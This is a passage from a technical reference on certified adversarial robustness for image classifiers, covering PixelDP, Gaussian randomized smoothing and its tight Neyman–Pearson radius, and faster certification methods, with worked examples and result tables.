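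The fourth option is to train a small auto-encoder with a noise layer inside it and feed its output to an existing classifier. An auto-encoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input, and people often use one to remove noise from images. In the proof, the whole classifier counts as post-processing. This design made PixelDP feasible on ImageNet, because Lecuyer and colleagues could take Google's pre-trained Inception-v3, which has 48 layers and 23 million parameters, and fine-tune it briefly behind the auto-encoder.

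Many modern networks contain skip connections, which copy the output of one layer past several others and add it back later. For all four options, a skip connection must not lead from before the noise to after it. Otherwise the later layers would receive a signal that bypassed the noise, and the post-processing argument would fail. In the worst case, those layers would use only that signal, leaving the network as vulnerable as an undefended one. Skip connections that lie wholly after the noise are allowed, so PixelDP works on residual networks, which depend on them.

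### Holding the sensitivity fixed during training

When noise is added inside the network rather than to the image, training can weaken the noise's effect, most easily by enlarging the weights before it. If the first layer's weights grow by a factor of 100, the same noise becomes 100 times weaker relative to the signal. But the sensitivity also grows by a factor of 100, so an attacker's change is amplified just as much and the guarantee becomes worthless.

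Lecuyer and colleagues prevent this by constraining the layers before the noise. For the l1 defences, they rescale the columns of the weight matrix to length 1. For the l2 defence, they project the matrix after each training step to push its singular values towards 1, so that the layer cannot stretch any input. They train the layers after the noise as usual, with the original loss.

Each training example passes through the network with a single draw of noise, and scores are averaged over draws only at prediction. Training on noisy copies raises the score of the correct class across the region the noise covers. This widens the gap between the average scores, which must be wide for the certificate to hold.

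On the smaller image sets, Lecuyer and colleagues also had to stop the networks from standardising each image by its own mean and spread, because this makes the sensitivity different for every image. The accuracy of the undefended networks went up after this change.

### Prediction from a finite number of runs

PixelDP estimates the average scores from n runs with fresh noise. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any independent quantities between 0 and 1, gives a margin of error. With K classes and a chosen confidence η,

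margin = √( ln(2K / (1 − η)) / (2n) )

With probability at least η, all K true averages lie within this margin of their estimates. The certificate uses the lower bound for the top class and the upper bound for every other class. The certificate is wrong with probability at most 1 − η, and only because of sampling error.

To find the certified radius, the defender holds σ and the sensitivity fixed and searches for the largest L at which the certificate condition holds. With Gaussian noise, the defender does this by trying different values of ε. Each ε determines the largest δ that the condition allows, and ε and δ together determine L.

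Repeated runs do not weaken PixelDP's robustness guarantee. The lemma's bound holds for the true average whether or not anyone estimates it, and extra runs only make the estimate more precise. If the aim were privacy, repeated runs would be a serious problem, because averaging hundreds of noisy copies of a record gradually reveals it. Privacy accounting therefore counts every copy as a further loss of privacy.

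The repeated runs take time. Lecuyer and colleagues measured 0.01 seconds for one run on a CIFAR-10 image, 0.13 seconds for 100 runs and 1.23 seconds for 1,000. They found that about 300 runs were typically enough to certify a prediction, which took 42 times as long as a single run. Picking the winning label without a certificate needed only 25 runs and took about three times as long as a single run. In a 2019 talk, they used Hoeffding's inequality to give a worst-case figure of about 1,500 runs to separate two scores that differ by 0.1, with ten classes and 99% confidence. Training takes barely longer than usual, at 0.66 seconds per step instead of 0.65, whereas adversarial training has to attack every image at every step.

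The defender can also count votes instead of averaging scores by giving the winning class of each run a 1 and every other class a 0. The lemma still applies, since 0 and 1 are within the permitted range. On CIFAR-10, voting certified more predictions because it spreads the averages further apart and allows a tighter confidence interval than Hoeffding's. The voting networks were slightly less accurate under actual attacks.

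### A worked example

Suppose a defender adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.25 to the image itself, so the sensitivity is 1. The highest average score is 0.8 and the next is 0.1. For each ε, the certificate condition allows δ up to

δ = (0.8 − 0.1 × e^(2ε)) / (1 + e^ε)

and the Gaussian rule, solved for L, then gives a certified l2 radius of

L = 0.25 × ε / √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

| ε | Largest δ | Certified l2 radius |
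|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.199 | 0.065 |
| 0.7 | 0.131 | 0.082 |
| 0.9 | 0.056 | 0.090 |
| 1.0 | 0.016 | 0.085 |

A small ε leaves most of the gap between the scores unused, and a large ε forces δ to be too small. The best ε is about 0.90. As a check, e^0.9 is 2.46, so an attack of size 0.090 leaves the top class with at least (0.8 − 0.056)/2.46 = 0.302 and the runner-up with at most 2.46 × 0.1 + 0.056 = 0.302. These limits are equal, so the proof covers all smaller attacks but no larger ones.

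This radius assumes that the defender knows the averages exactly. If 0.8 and 0.1 are instead estimates from 300 runs, with ten classes and 95% confidence, each has a margin of error of 0.10 and the radius falls to 0.052. The radius is 0.067 with 1,000 runs and 0.082 with 10,000.

The certificate is still conservative, mostly because the privacy bound is loose. At ε = 0.9 and an attack size of 0.090, the Gaussian rule gives a δ of 0.056, but computing δ directly from the two overlapping bell curves gives about 0.001. Cohen and colleagues called the early guarantees loose and replaced them with a tight one. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) later derived the same tight radius from a newer form of differential privacy, which replaces the single pair (ε, δ) with a limit on how well any statistical test could tell the two inputs apart.

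The Gaussian rule also holds only for ε up to 1, which caps the radius. Even if the top class had an average of 1 and every other class 0, the largest radius would be 0.57 times σ, or 0.14 in this example, and only more noise could raise it.

### What the noise costs and what it certifies

Lecuyer and colleagues tested PixelDP on five image datasets: ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes), SVHN (house numbers from street photographs) and MNIST (handwritten digits). They used Inception-v3 with an auto-encoder in front of it for ImageNet, a residual network with 36 million parameters for the CIFAR datasets and SVHN, and a small convolutional network for MNIST. The l2 defence added Gaussian noise after the first convolution, which for ImageNet was inside the auto-encoder. The table gives accuracy on unaltered images for networks built to withstand perturbations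 of different l2 sizes L, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Network | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.2% | 96.3% | 95.5% | 78.6% | 77.5% |
| Built for L = 0.03 | 99.1% | 96.1% | 93.3% | 73.4% | not tested |
| Built for L = 0.1 | 99.1% | 93.1% | 87.0% | 62.4% | 68.3% |
| Built for L = 0.3 | 98.2% | 79.6% | 70.9% | 44.3% | 57.7% |
| Built for L = 1.0 | 11% | 28.2% | 44.3% | 22.1% | 37.7% |

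At L = 0.1, the noise lowers accuracy by 9.2 percentage points on ImageNet and 8.5 on CIFAR-10. Lecuyer and colleagues report a certified accuracy of about 60% for l2 attacks up to 0.1. For ImageNet that figure is slightly too high, since the detailed results give 59% for attacks smaller than 0.09. In the slides of the 2019 talk, a network with 68% ordinary accuracy had a certified accuracy of 63% at a radius of 0.05 and zero at 0.1. A noisier network, with 58% ordinary accuracy, had a certified accuracy of 53% at 0.05, 49% at 0.1 and 40% at 0.2. A guarantee at 0.1 on ImageNet therefore lowered ordinary accuracy by about 20 points and covered about half the images.

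The cap on the radius probably explains the sudden drop to zero. A network built for L = 0.1 has noise of standard deviation 0.254, so no prediction can have a radius above 0.145, even with perfect scores. With 1,000 classes the sampling margins are wide, and 300 runs at 95% confidence would lower the cap to about 0.083. The CIFAR-10 results fit the same pattern. The network built for L = 0.1 had higher certified accuracy up to a radius of 0.14, and the one built for L = 0.3 had higher certified accuracy beyond that. A designer has to decide in advance which attack size matters, because noise suited to one size is too weak for larger attacks and needlessly lowers accuracy against smaller ones.

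These sizes are small in practical terms. An l2 budget of 0.1 lets an attacker change one colour value by about 25 of its 255 levels, or all 268,203 values of an Inception-v3 image by about a twentieth of a level each. Later methods certify larger radii, but *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, by Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues including Lecuyer (2025), still says that defences of this family certify only against small attacks and reduce accuracy.

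For l1 attacks, the designer can use either Laplace or Gaussian noise. On CIFAR-10 at L = 0.1, Laplace noise gave 90.5% ordinary accuracy and 73% certified accuracy at an l1 radius of 0.19, compared with 88.9% and 65.4% for Gaussian noise. At L = 0.3, Gaussian noise gave the higher certified accuracy, by about 1.5 points.

### Accuracy under actual attacks

Lecuyer and colleagues also attacked their own networks, on 1,000 test images per dataset. They used the C&W attack and averaged its gradients over 20 noise draws at each step, which avoided the main mistake of the earlier noise defences. A version of PGD that averaged over 15 draws and started from 15 random points was slightly less effective than C&W.

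On ImageNet, an attack of l2 size 0.5 cut the accuracy of the undefended Inception-v3 to 11%, while the network built for L = 0.1 stayed above 60%. At size 1.5, accuracy was 0% for the undefended network, 30% for the L = 0.1 network and more than 39% for the L = 0.3 network. All these attacks are larger than the certificates cover, so a better attack could lower these figures.

The earlier certified defence in the comparison came from Eric Wong and Zico Kolter. It trains a network to minimise a provable bound on its worst-case error, and at the time it worked only for small networks. On SVHN, their network had two convolution layers and classified 79.6% of clean images correctly, compared with 93.1% for PixelDP on a large residual network. Under l2 attacks of size 0.5, PixelDP kept about 55% accuracy and the earlier defence 17%. These results support the claim that PixelDP scales better,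 but they don't show how much the noise itself helped, because the two networks differed greatly in size and Wong and Kolter had trained theirs against l-infinity attacks.

On CIFAR-10, PixelDP was compared with a network from Aleksander Madry's laboratory, the strongest uncertified defence at the time. That network was trained on adversarial examples that PGD generated anew at every step. Accuracy on clean images was almost equal, at 87.0% for PixelDP and 87.3% for the Madry network, and it remained about equal under l2 attacks up to a size of 1.2. The Madry network was trained against l-infinity attacks, however, so the l2 comparison did not test it at its strongest. Unlike the Madry network, PixelDP also provided a proof for individual predictions.

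That proof is useful even when the defender doesn't know whether an input has been altered. If the received image has a certified radius of 0.05, then every image within 0.05 of it gets the same label, including the original if the attacker moved it no further than that. Lecuyer and colleagues tried acting only on predictions that passed this check. More than 60% of CIFAR-10 images passed, and 93.9% of those predictions were correct. Under attacks as large as 1.1, these predictions were up to ten points more accurate than the Madry network's.

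Part of this advantage arises because PixelDP could skip the images that were difficult for it, which would make almost any classifier look better, while the Madry network had to classify every image. For attacks larger than 0.05, passing the check also guarantees nothing about the original image. Even an adversarial example can pass if the attacker has moved the image well inside the wrong class's region.

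### Weak results in l-infinity

PixelDP does badly against l-infinity attackers. The exact sensitivity of a linear layer to such an attacker is hard to compute, so Lecuyer and colleagues use a general inequality instead. A change of at most c in each of n values has an l2 length of at most √n × c, so an l2 certificate of radius r covers l-infinity attacks only up to size r/√n.

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so √n is 28. Earlier certified defences had certified accuracies of 91.6% and 65% on MNIST at an l-infinity size of 0.1. To match them by converting from l2, PixelDP would need an l2 radius of 0.1 × 28 = 2.8. Its network built for L = 0.3 reached 91.6% at a radius of 0.19 and 65% at 0.39. On SVHN, PixelDP would need a radius of 0.56 to match the earlier guarantee, but its radius was about 0.1. For an Inception-v3 image, √n is 518, so an l2 radius of 0.09 guarantees an l-infinity radius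 of 0.00017, which is less than a twentieth of one brightness level.

Accuracy under actual l-infinity attacks was better, but PixelDP no longer matched adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 69% at an attack size of 0.01, eight points below the Madry network's. At 0.06 it fell to 0%, while the Madry network still had 22%. On SVHN, PixelDP was more accurate than Wong and Kolter's defence up to an attack size of 0.015 (58.8% against 57.1%), but less accurate at 0.03 (22.8% against 32.7%).

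### Adding privacy for the training data

PixelDP uses the mathematics of differential privacy but does not protect the training set. *Heterogeneous Gaussian Mechanism* (Phan, Vu and colleagues, 2019) combines robustness and training-data privacy in a method called Secure-SGD. As in PixelDP, noise in the first hidden layer provides the robustness certificate. Separately, the training procedure limits each example's influence on each update and adds noise to the updates, which makes the learned weights differentially private. The two kinds of noise have separate budgets.

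Phan and colleagues object to the limit of ε ≤ 1 in PixelDP's Gaussian rule, and they prove a version without it:

σ ≥ Δ × L × (√s + √(s + ε)) / (√2 × ε), where s = ln(√(2/π) / δ)

For scores of 0.8 and 0.1, the radius only rises from 0.0904 to about 0.0907, since the best ε was already below 1. The radius grows more for confident predictions. With scores of 0.99 and 0.001 and the same noise of 0.25, PixelDP's rule gives a radius of 0.14 and the new rule gives 0.24. Secure-SGD also spreads its noise unevenly, adding more to the neurons through which an attacker could raise the error most.

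A later method, StoBatch, puts Laplace noise in both the input and the first hidden layer and adds adversarial training. Phan, Thai and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning*, add up the privacy losses from the two noise sources. If the input noise alone certifies a radius κ and the hidden noise alone certifies φ, the combined radius is κφ/(κ + φ). This is smaller than either κ or φ (½ if both are 1), though they present it as an advantage over noise in one place. Adding the losses makes sense for a classifier that receives two separate noisy versions of the image. In StoBatch, the hidden layer receives the image only after the input noise is added, so by post-processing the input noise alone would already certify κ for the same average scores.

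In Phan and colleagues' l-infinity tests on CIFAR-10, averaged over a range of attack sizes, StoBatch had a certified accuracy of 42.6% and Secure-SGD had 19.6%. On MNIST, PixelDP had higher certified accuracy than StoBatch against small attacks, which they attribute to PixelDP not sacrificing accuracy to protect the training data. StoBatch had higher certified accuracy against larger attacks.

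## Gaussian smoothing: the tight certificate and the sampling it needs

PixelDP's certificate was valid but much smaller than necessary. In the worked example above, with average scores of 0.8 and 0.1 and noise of standard deviation 0.25, it certified the label as stable only up to an l2 distance of 0.090, although the same scores and noise guarantee stability up to 0.265. Two papers closed this gap within about a year by improving the proof. Both left the defence unchanged, with Gaussian noise on the image and a vote over many runs.

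### A first improvement with Rényi divergence

Li, Chen and colleagues, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, first released in 2018, replaced the pair (ε, δ) with a Rényi divergence. This is a single number for how different two distributions P and Q are. For an order α above 1, it is

D(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) × log E[(P(z)/Q(z))^α], with z drawn from Q

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they separate. With Gaussian noise, an attacker who moves the image by an l2 distance r creates a divergence of αr²/(2σ²) between the noisy copies of the original and altered images. Running a classifier on the copies cannot increase it, so the divergence between the vote distributions for the two images is at most αr²/(2σ²).

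The votes have to differ by a minimum amount before the winner changes. Let pA be the vote share of the top class and pB that of the runner-up. The cheapest way to change the winner is to bring these two classes level, which takes a divergence of at least

−log(1 − pA − pB + 2M), where M = ((pA^(1−α) + pB^(1−α)) / 2)^(1/(1−α))

M is a kind of average of the two shares. The label is safe while the attacker's divergence stays below this minimum, that is, while

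r < σ × √( −(2/α) × log(1 − pA − pB + 2M) )

The defender can choose whichever α gives the largest radius. For shares of 0.8 and 0.1, the best α is about 1.35, M is 0.235 and the radius is 0.228. This is two and a half times PixelDP's radius, but the same shares can support a larger one.

### The exact radius

Cohen and colleagues found the largest one. Their certified radius is

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

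Here Φ(t) is the probability that a normally distributed number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, gives the threshold t for a given probability. Half of the distribution lies below 0, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0. The other values used here are Φ⁻¹(0.8) = 0.84, Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.999) = 3.09. In the example, R = 0.125 × (0.84 + 1.28) = 0.265.

With only two classes, pB is 1 − pA and the formula shortens to R = σ × Φ⁻¹(pA). The radius is proportional to σ for fixed vote shares, and it grows without limit as pA approaches 1, whereas PixelDP's rule could never certify more than 0.57σ. More noise also makes the base classifier's predictions less consistent, which lowers pA, so raising σ does not always give a larger radius.

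### The proof: the worst classifier is a half-space

Suppose an attacker moves the image x by a vector v of length r. The noisy copies of the original image form a bell-shaped cloud centred on x, and those of the altered image form an identical cloud centred on x + v. The defender knows only that the set of images f labels "panda" contains 80% of the first cloud. The proof requires the smallest share of the second cloud that such a set could contain.

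The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from 1933 about the most powerful statistical tests, gives the answer. For a noisy image z, let t be the distance from x to z measured along the direction of the attack. The altered image is more likely to produce z than the original is, by a factor of

exp( (r × t − r²/2) / σ² )

This factor depends only on t, the position along the direction of the attack, because all other directions cancel out, and it increases with t. To contain much of the first cloud and little of the second, a set should consist of the images with the smallest factors, which are those with t below some threshold. These images form a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, which here is perpendicular to the attack. The half-space contains 80% of the first cloud when the threshold is 0.84σ.

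No other set with 80% of the first cloud has a smaller share of the second. Any other such set replaces part of the half-space with a region beyond the threshold that holds the same share of the first cloud. The factor is higher there, so the replacement can only increase the set's share of the second cloud.

Along the attack direction, the second cloud is centred at t = r. The half-space therefore contains a share of the second cloud equal to

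Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ)

and "panda" keeps at least this share of the votes. For the runner-up the argument runs in reverse. Its worst region is a half-space at the far end of the attack direction, and its share rises to at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ)

"Panda" still wins if the lower limit on its share exceeds the upper limit on the runner-up's. Since Φ is increasing, this happens when Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ > Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ, which simplifies to r < R.

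In the example, an attack of size 0.1 leaves "panda" with at least 67% of the votes and "gibbon" with at most 19%. At 0.2 the limits are 52% and 32%, and at 0.265 they meet at 41%.

The proof holds for any number of classes and any architecture of f, and f need not be deterministic. Cohen and colleagues cite a later result that extends the proof from votes to average scores. If a score lies between 0 and 1, an attack of size r changes Φ⁻¹ of its average by at most r/σ, so the same formula applies to the average scores that PixelDP used.

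### Why the privacy argument gave a third of the radius

The following radii all come from shares of 0.8 and 0.1 and noise of 0.25.

| Argument | Certified l2 radius |
|---|---|
| PixelDP's condition with its Gaussian rule | 0.090 |
| Overlap of the two clouds alone | 0.227 |
| Rényi divergence | 0.228 |
| PixelDP's condition with the exact δ | 0.231 |
| Neyman–Pearson | 0.265 |

The overlap argument from the start of this reference uses the fact that an attack of size r can change the probability of any event by at most 2Φ(r/(2σ)) − 1. The two shares are 0.7 apart, so the winner cannot change while this bound is below 0.35. This gives a radius of 0.227, which is larger than the radius from PixelDP's Gaussian rule, even though the overlap argument doesn't use ε. Most of the loss comes from the rule's inflated δ. Computing δ exactly from the two clouds, with the rest of PixelDP's argument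 unchanged, raises its radius to 0.231.

The remaining gap arises because a single pair (ε, δ) describes the overlap of the two noise distributions only roughly, whereas the Neyman–Pearson argument uses the exact ratio of their densities at every point.

### What "tight" means and what it leaves out

Cohen and colleagues proved that their radius R is tight. For any attack longer than R, the half-space classifier from the proof has exactly the vote shares pA and pB on the original image, but its top class loses the vote on the altered one. A defender who knows only the two shares and σ therefore cannot certify a larger radius. The attacks that such a defender can rule out form exactly an l2 ball, which is why Gaussian noise suits the l2 norm.

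The result concerns the worst classifier with those shares, and the defender's own network may be much more robust. Cohen and colleagues construct an extreme case with a one-dimensional input and σ = 1. Their classifier f returns class B between −0.613 and 0.613 and class A everywhere else. At x = 0, class A gets 54% of the votes, so the certified radius is only 0.1. But moving x in either direction shifts the noise away from the interval and gives class A even more votes. The smoothed classifier g therefore returns class A for every input, so no attack of any size can change its prediction.

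By contrast, if f is a linear classifier with two classes, then g is identical to f, and the certified radius equals the distance from the input to the decision boundary.

Neural networks lie somewhere in between. Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier with a version of PGD that averaged its gradients over noise draws. They looked for adversarial examples beyond the certified radius R of each correctly classified image, and found one within 1.5R for 17% of the images and within 2R for 53%. For the rest, the experiment cannot show whether the prediction was stable out to 2R or the attack missed an adversarial example. To certify a larger radius, a defender would need to know more about f than two vote shares, such as its vote shares under a second kind of noise.

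### Prediction, and when to abstain

The formula depends on pA and pB, which the defender can only estimate from a finite number of runs. Cohen and colleagues give separate procedures for predicting a label and for certifying it.

To make a prediction, the defender runs f on n noisy copies of the input and counts the votes for the two leading classes. If these classes were tied, each of their votes would be a fair coin toss. The procedure returns the leading class only if fair coin tosses would produce a split at least this lopsided with probability at most α, the chosen error rate. Otherwise it abstains. The probability that it returns a class other than g(x) is therefore at most α. With 100 votes between the two classes and α = 0.001, the procedure returns the leading class if the split is 67 to 33 but abstains if it is 66 to 34.

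The table gives the results on ImageNet at σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001.

| Runs per image | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

Increasing the number of runs from 100 to 10,000 reduced abstentions by 11 percentage points, adding 4 points of correct answers and 7 points of wrong ones. Using 100 runs therefore lowered accuracy only slightly, and took 0.15 seconds per image instead of 15.

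An attacker can also try to make the classifier abstain. An attack within the certified radius can bring the vote close to a tie, though it cannot change which class wins. In the example with shares of 0.8 and 0.1, where the certified radius is 0.265, an attack of size 0.2 may change the vote to 52% against 32%. A procedure with 100 runs would usually abstain on that split. Cohen and colleagues point out that a defender concerned about this could certify a smaller radius within which the winner keeps a set lead. The two limits from the proof determine that radius.

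### Certification

Certification needs a reliable lower limit on pA, and for this the procedure uses two separate sets of runs.

1. It runs f on a small number of noisy copies, typically 100, and takes the most frequent class as its guess for the winner.
2. It runs f on a large number of fresh noisy copies, typically 100,000, and counts the votes for that class only.
3. It computes a lower limit on pA from this count, using the Clopper–Pearson method.
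4. If the limit is above ½, it returns the class with a radius of σ × Φ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise it abstains.

The Clopper–Pearson lower limit is the share at which a count at least as high as the observed one has probability α. At any lower share, such a count would be less likely. The true share is at or above this limit with probability at least 1 − α for any number of runs, because the method uses the exact binomial distribution instead of an approximation.

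The defender has to use separate runs to pick the winning class and to measure its share of the votes. The class that wins a vote has often received slightly more than its true share by chance, and measuring on the same runs would include that excess in the estimate. With fresh runs, a wrong guess usually leads only to an abstention, because a class that is not the true winner has a true share of at most one half and will rarely pass the last step.

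The procedure assumes the worst case instead of estimating pB. It treats every vote not cast for the winner as going to a single runner-up, so pB = 1 − pA. Cohen and colleagues found that this is usually close to the truth. When it isn't, the assumption makes the radius smaller. In the example, "gibbon" gets only half of the votes that don't go to "panda", so the assumption reduces the radius from 0.265 to 0.210.

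Estimating pA from samples reduces the radius a little further, because the certificate uses a lower limit on pA. If 80,000 of 100,000 runs return "panda", the lower limit is 79.6% and the radius is 0.207. If 800 of 1,000 do, the limit is 75.8% and the radius is 0.175.

### The ceiling set by sampling

For confident predictions, the number of runs matters much more. Suppose f returns "panda" on every noisy image, so the true radius is infinite. After n unanimous votes, the defender still cannot rule out that a small share of noisy copies would get another label. The lower limit on pA is α^(1/n), so the certified radius is σ × Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). For α = 0.001, this gives the following ceilings on the radius.

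| Unanimous runs | Lower limit on pA | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 99.931% | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 99.9931% | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99931% | 4.35σ |

Each tenfold increase in the number of runs adds less to the certified radius than the one before. Raising the radius from 3.8σ to 4.35σ requires the defender to rule out events that are ten times rarer, because the tails of the bell curve are so thin. A radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 unanimous runs.

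The error rate α affects the ceiling much less than the number of runs does. With 100,000 runs, reducing α from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the ceiling only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ. Li and colleagues considered 100 runs sufficient, but at their 95% confidence level, even a unanimous vote over 100 runs could certify at most 1.9σ with the exact formula.

### The first results

Cohen and colleagues tested the method with 100,000 runs per image and an error rate of 0.001. On ImageNet they used a ResNet-50 and certified 500 test images. The table gives certified accuracy at different l2 radii, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The column for radius 0 is ordinary accuracy.

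| Noise σ | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |

On CIFAR-10 they used a residual network with 110 layers and the full test set.

| Noise σ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
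| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 14% |

The sudden zeros come from the sampling ceiling. With σ = 0.25 it lies at 0.95, so no image can have a certified radius of 1.0, however robust the classifier is there. With σ = 0.50 it lies at 1.91. (The paper's own summary credits the 19% at radius 2.0 to the network with σ = 0.50 and 57% ordinary accuracy. That radius is above its ceiling, and the detailed results show that the figure belongs to the network with σ = 1.00 and 44% ordinary accuracy.)

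These results improved greatly on those of PixelDP, whose noisier ImageNet network had an accuracy of 58% on unaltered images and a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.1. The new method certified the same share of images at a radius of 0.5 and was nine percentage points more accurate on unaltered images. The better proof accounts for only part of the gain, since the networks, noise levels and numbers of runs also differed.

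Smoothing also compared well with certificates that involve no randomness. On CIFAR-10, the strongest of these was a later version of Wong and Kolter's method. Smoothing had higher certified accuracy at all but the smallest radii when both methods used the same small network, and at every radius when smoothing used the 110-layer network. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to the heavy constraints that the other method places on a network during training, which leave many of its weights at zero. Smoothing does not constrain the base classifier, but its certificates, unlike those of the other method, each have a small chance of being wrong. Later training methods have raised the certified accuracy of smoothing well above these figures.

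Certification was slow, taking 15 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds per image on ImageNet. At that speed, certifying all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set would take 64 days.

### Stopping early

A defender often needs to know only whether the radius reaches a required size, so the easiest way to reduce sampling is to stop once that is settled. If the required radius is 0.5 at σ = 0.5, the true vote share has to exceed 84%, and 40 unanimous votes establish this at an error rate of 0.001. The other 99,960 of 100,000 runs would only measure how much larger the radius is.

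The Clopper–Pearson limit is valid only if the number of runs is fixed in advance. A defender who recomputed it after every run and stopped at the first favourable result would have many chances to be lucky, and the true error rate would exceed α. A confidence sequence solves this problem by giving a limit for each number of runs, such that all the limits hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − α. Each limit is slightly weaker than a single Clopper–Pearson limit would be, but the defender can check the result after every run and stop at any point.

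Václav Voráček applied confidence sequences to smoothing in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024). In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), Lin, Mazumder and colleagues found that this method cut the time per image from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds on ImageNet. Certified accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point of the usual procedure at every radius they tested. The method changes only how the defender estimates pA, so the guarantee for each input keeps the same meaning and error rate.

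### Proxy certificates: a guarantee on average

Zargarbashi and colleagues save more computation by giving up the guarantee for individual inputs. Their method, ProxC, replaces the certificate with a faster test, and it limits how often that test is wrong across many inputs.

The low-compute test, or proxy, uses one noisy copy of the input and passes the prediction if the model's score for the predicted class is above a threshold λ. To set λ, the defender collects 200 to 500 unlabelled clean inputs and runs the full certificate once on each. A pass can be a mistake only for inputs that fail the full certificate, so the defender chooses the lowest λ at which the proxy passes such inputs rarely enough.

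"Rarely enough" has to allow for an attacker. Suppose the defender accepts a false approval for 5% of inputs. An attack changes the noisy copies and can raise the approval rate, but the Neyman–Pearson bound limits the increase. For attacks of size 0.14 and σ = 0.5, a rate of 2.7% on clean inputs can rise to at most 5%, because

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − 0.14/0.5) = 0.027

The defender therefore sets λ so that the rate on the clean inputs is at most 2.7%.

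The label still comes from a vote over 50 noisy copies, so a prediction with its proxy certificate takes 51 runs, compared with 2,000 for the full procedure. The defender can also use the proxy as a filter and run the full certificate only on the inputs the proxy rejects. The results below are for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with attacks of size 0.14 and σ = 0.5.

| Method | Runs per image | Predictions approved | Approved without a full certificate |
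|---|---|---|---|
| Full certificate | 2,000 | 70.1% | none |
| Proxy alone | 51 | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| Proxy, then full certificate | 829 | 72.4% | 2.3% |

The filter's approval rate is 2.3 points higher than the full certificate's because it also approves, without a proof, images that only the proxy accepts.

The proxy quickly falls further behind the full certificate as the radius grows. At 0.25 it approved 46.3% of images, compared with 64.9% for the full certificate, and at 0.5 it approved 29.0%, compared with 54.7%. At 0.75 it approved none, because the Neyman–Pearson correction reduces the permitted rate on clean inputs to 0.08%, and the method needs about 1,200 calibration inputs to establish a rate that low. A variant called ProxC-H runs the model up to 20,000 times on each calibration input but adds no computation at prediction time. It bounds the attacker's effect on each input separately,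 which is less wasteful than correcting the average. With a larger model, this variant raised the share of images approved at 0.5 from 37.5% to 49.8%, and at 0.75 from zero to 38.9%.

A full certificate means that this particular label is stable, except with a small probability that the defender chose. A proxy certificate means that, across many inputs, at most 5% will be approved even though an attack has changed their label. Zargarbashi and colleagues state that the rate can be higher for a rare class or any other subgroup. The 5% limit assumes that the clean inputs resemble the calibration set, and it holds only on average over possible calibration sets. In one test without any attack, the measured rate was 5.8%.

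The average protects a defender against an attacker who alters every input, but not against one who chooses which inputs to submit. Such an attacker could look for the few images on which the proxy fails and submit only those. Because the proxy draws fresh noise each time, they could also resubmit a rejected image. If the proxy approves an altered image 10% of the time, 20 attempts give an 88% chance of at least one approval. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest the method for uses that can tolerate some errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs deserve the full certificate.

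### Laplace-bridged smoothing: sampling from an approximation

Lin and colleagues avoid most of the noisy runs by approximating their results. Their method runs the network once, on the clean image. It also computes how the features in the network's second-to-last layer respond to small changes in the input, and treats this response as linear. Gaussian noise on the image then produces Gaussian noise on the class scores, whose spread the method can calculate. The method adds further spread for uncertainty about the last layer's weights.

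A formula called the Laplace bridge converts this Gaussian into a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities that sum to 1. The method draws 100,000 such lists and counts how often the predicted class has the highest probability. This takes little time because it doesn't require running the network. The method then treats the count like a count of votes, applies the Clopper–Pearson limit and computes the radius with the usual formula.

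This cut the time to certify a CIFAR-10 image from 691 seconds to 1.4 seconds for one compact network running on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small single-board computer. The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 on a data-centre GPU, using figures from Lin and colleagues.

| Method | Base classifier trained on noise | Certified at 0 | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
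| Ordinary sampling | yes | 63.4% | 41.4% | 21.8% | 9.8 |
| Confidence sequence | yes | 63.6% | 40.9% | 22.0% | 1.2 |
| Ordinary sampling | no | 8.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 9.8 |
| Laplace-bridged smoothing | no | 85.4% | 81.1% | 75.2% | 0.7 |

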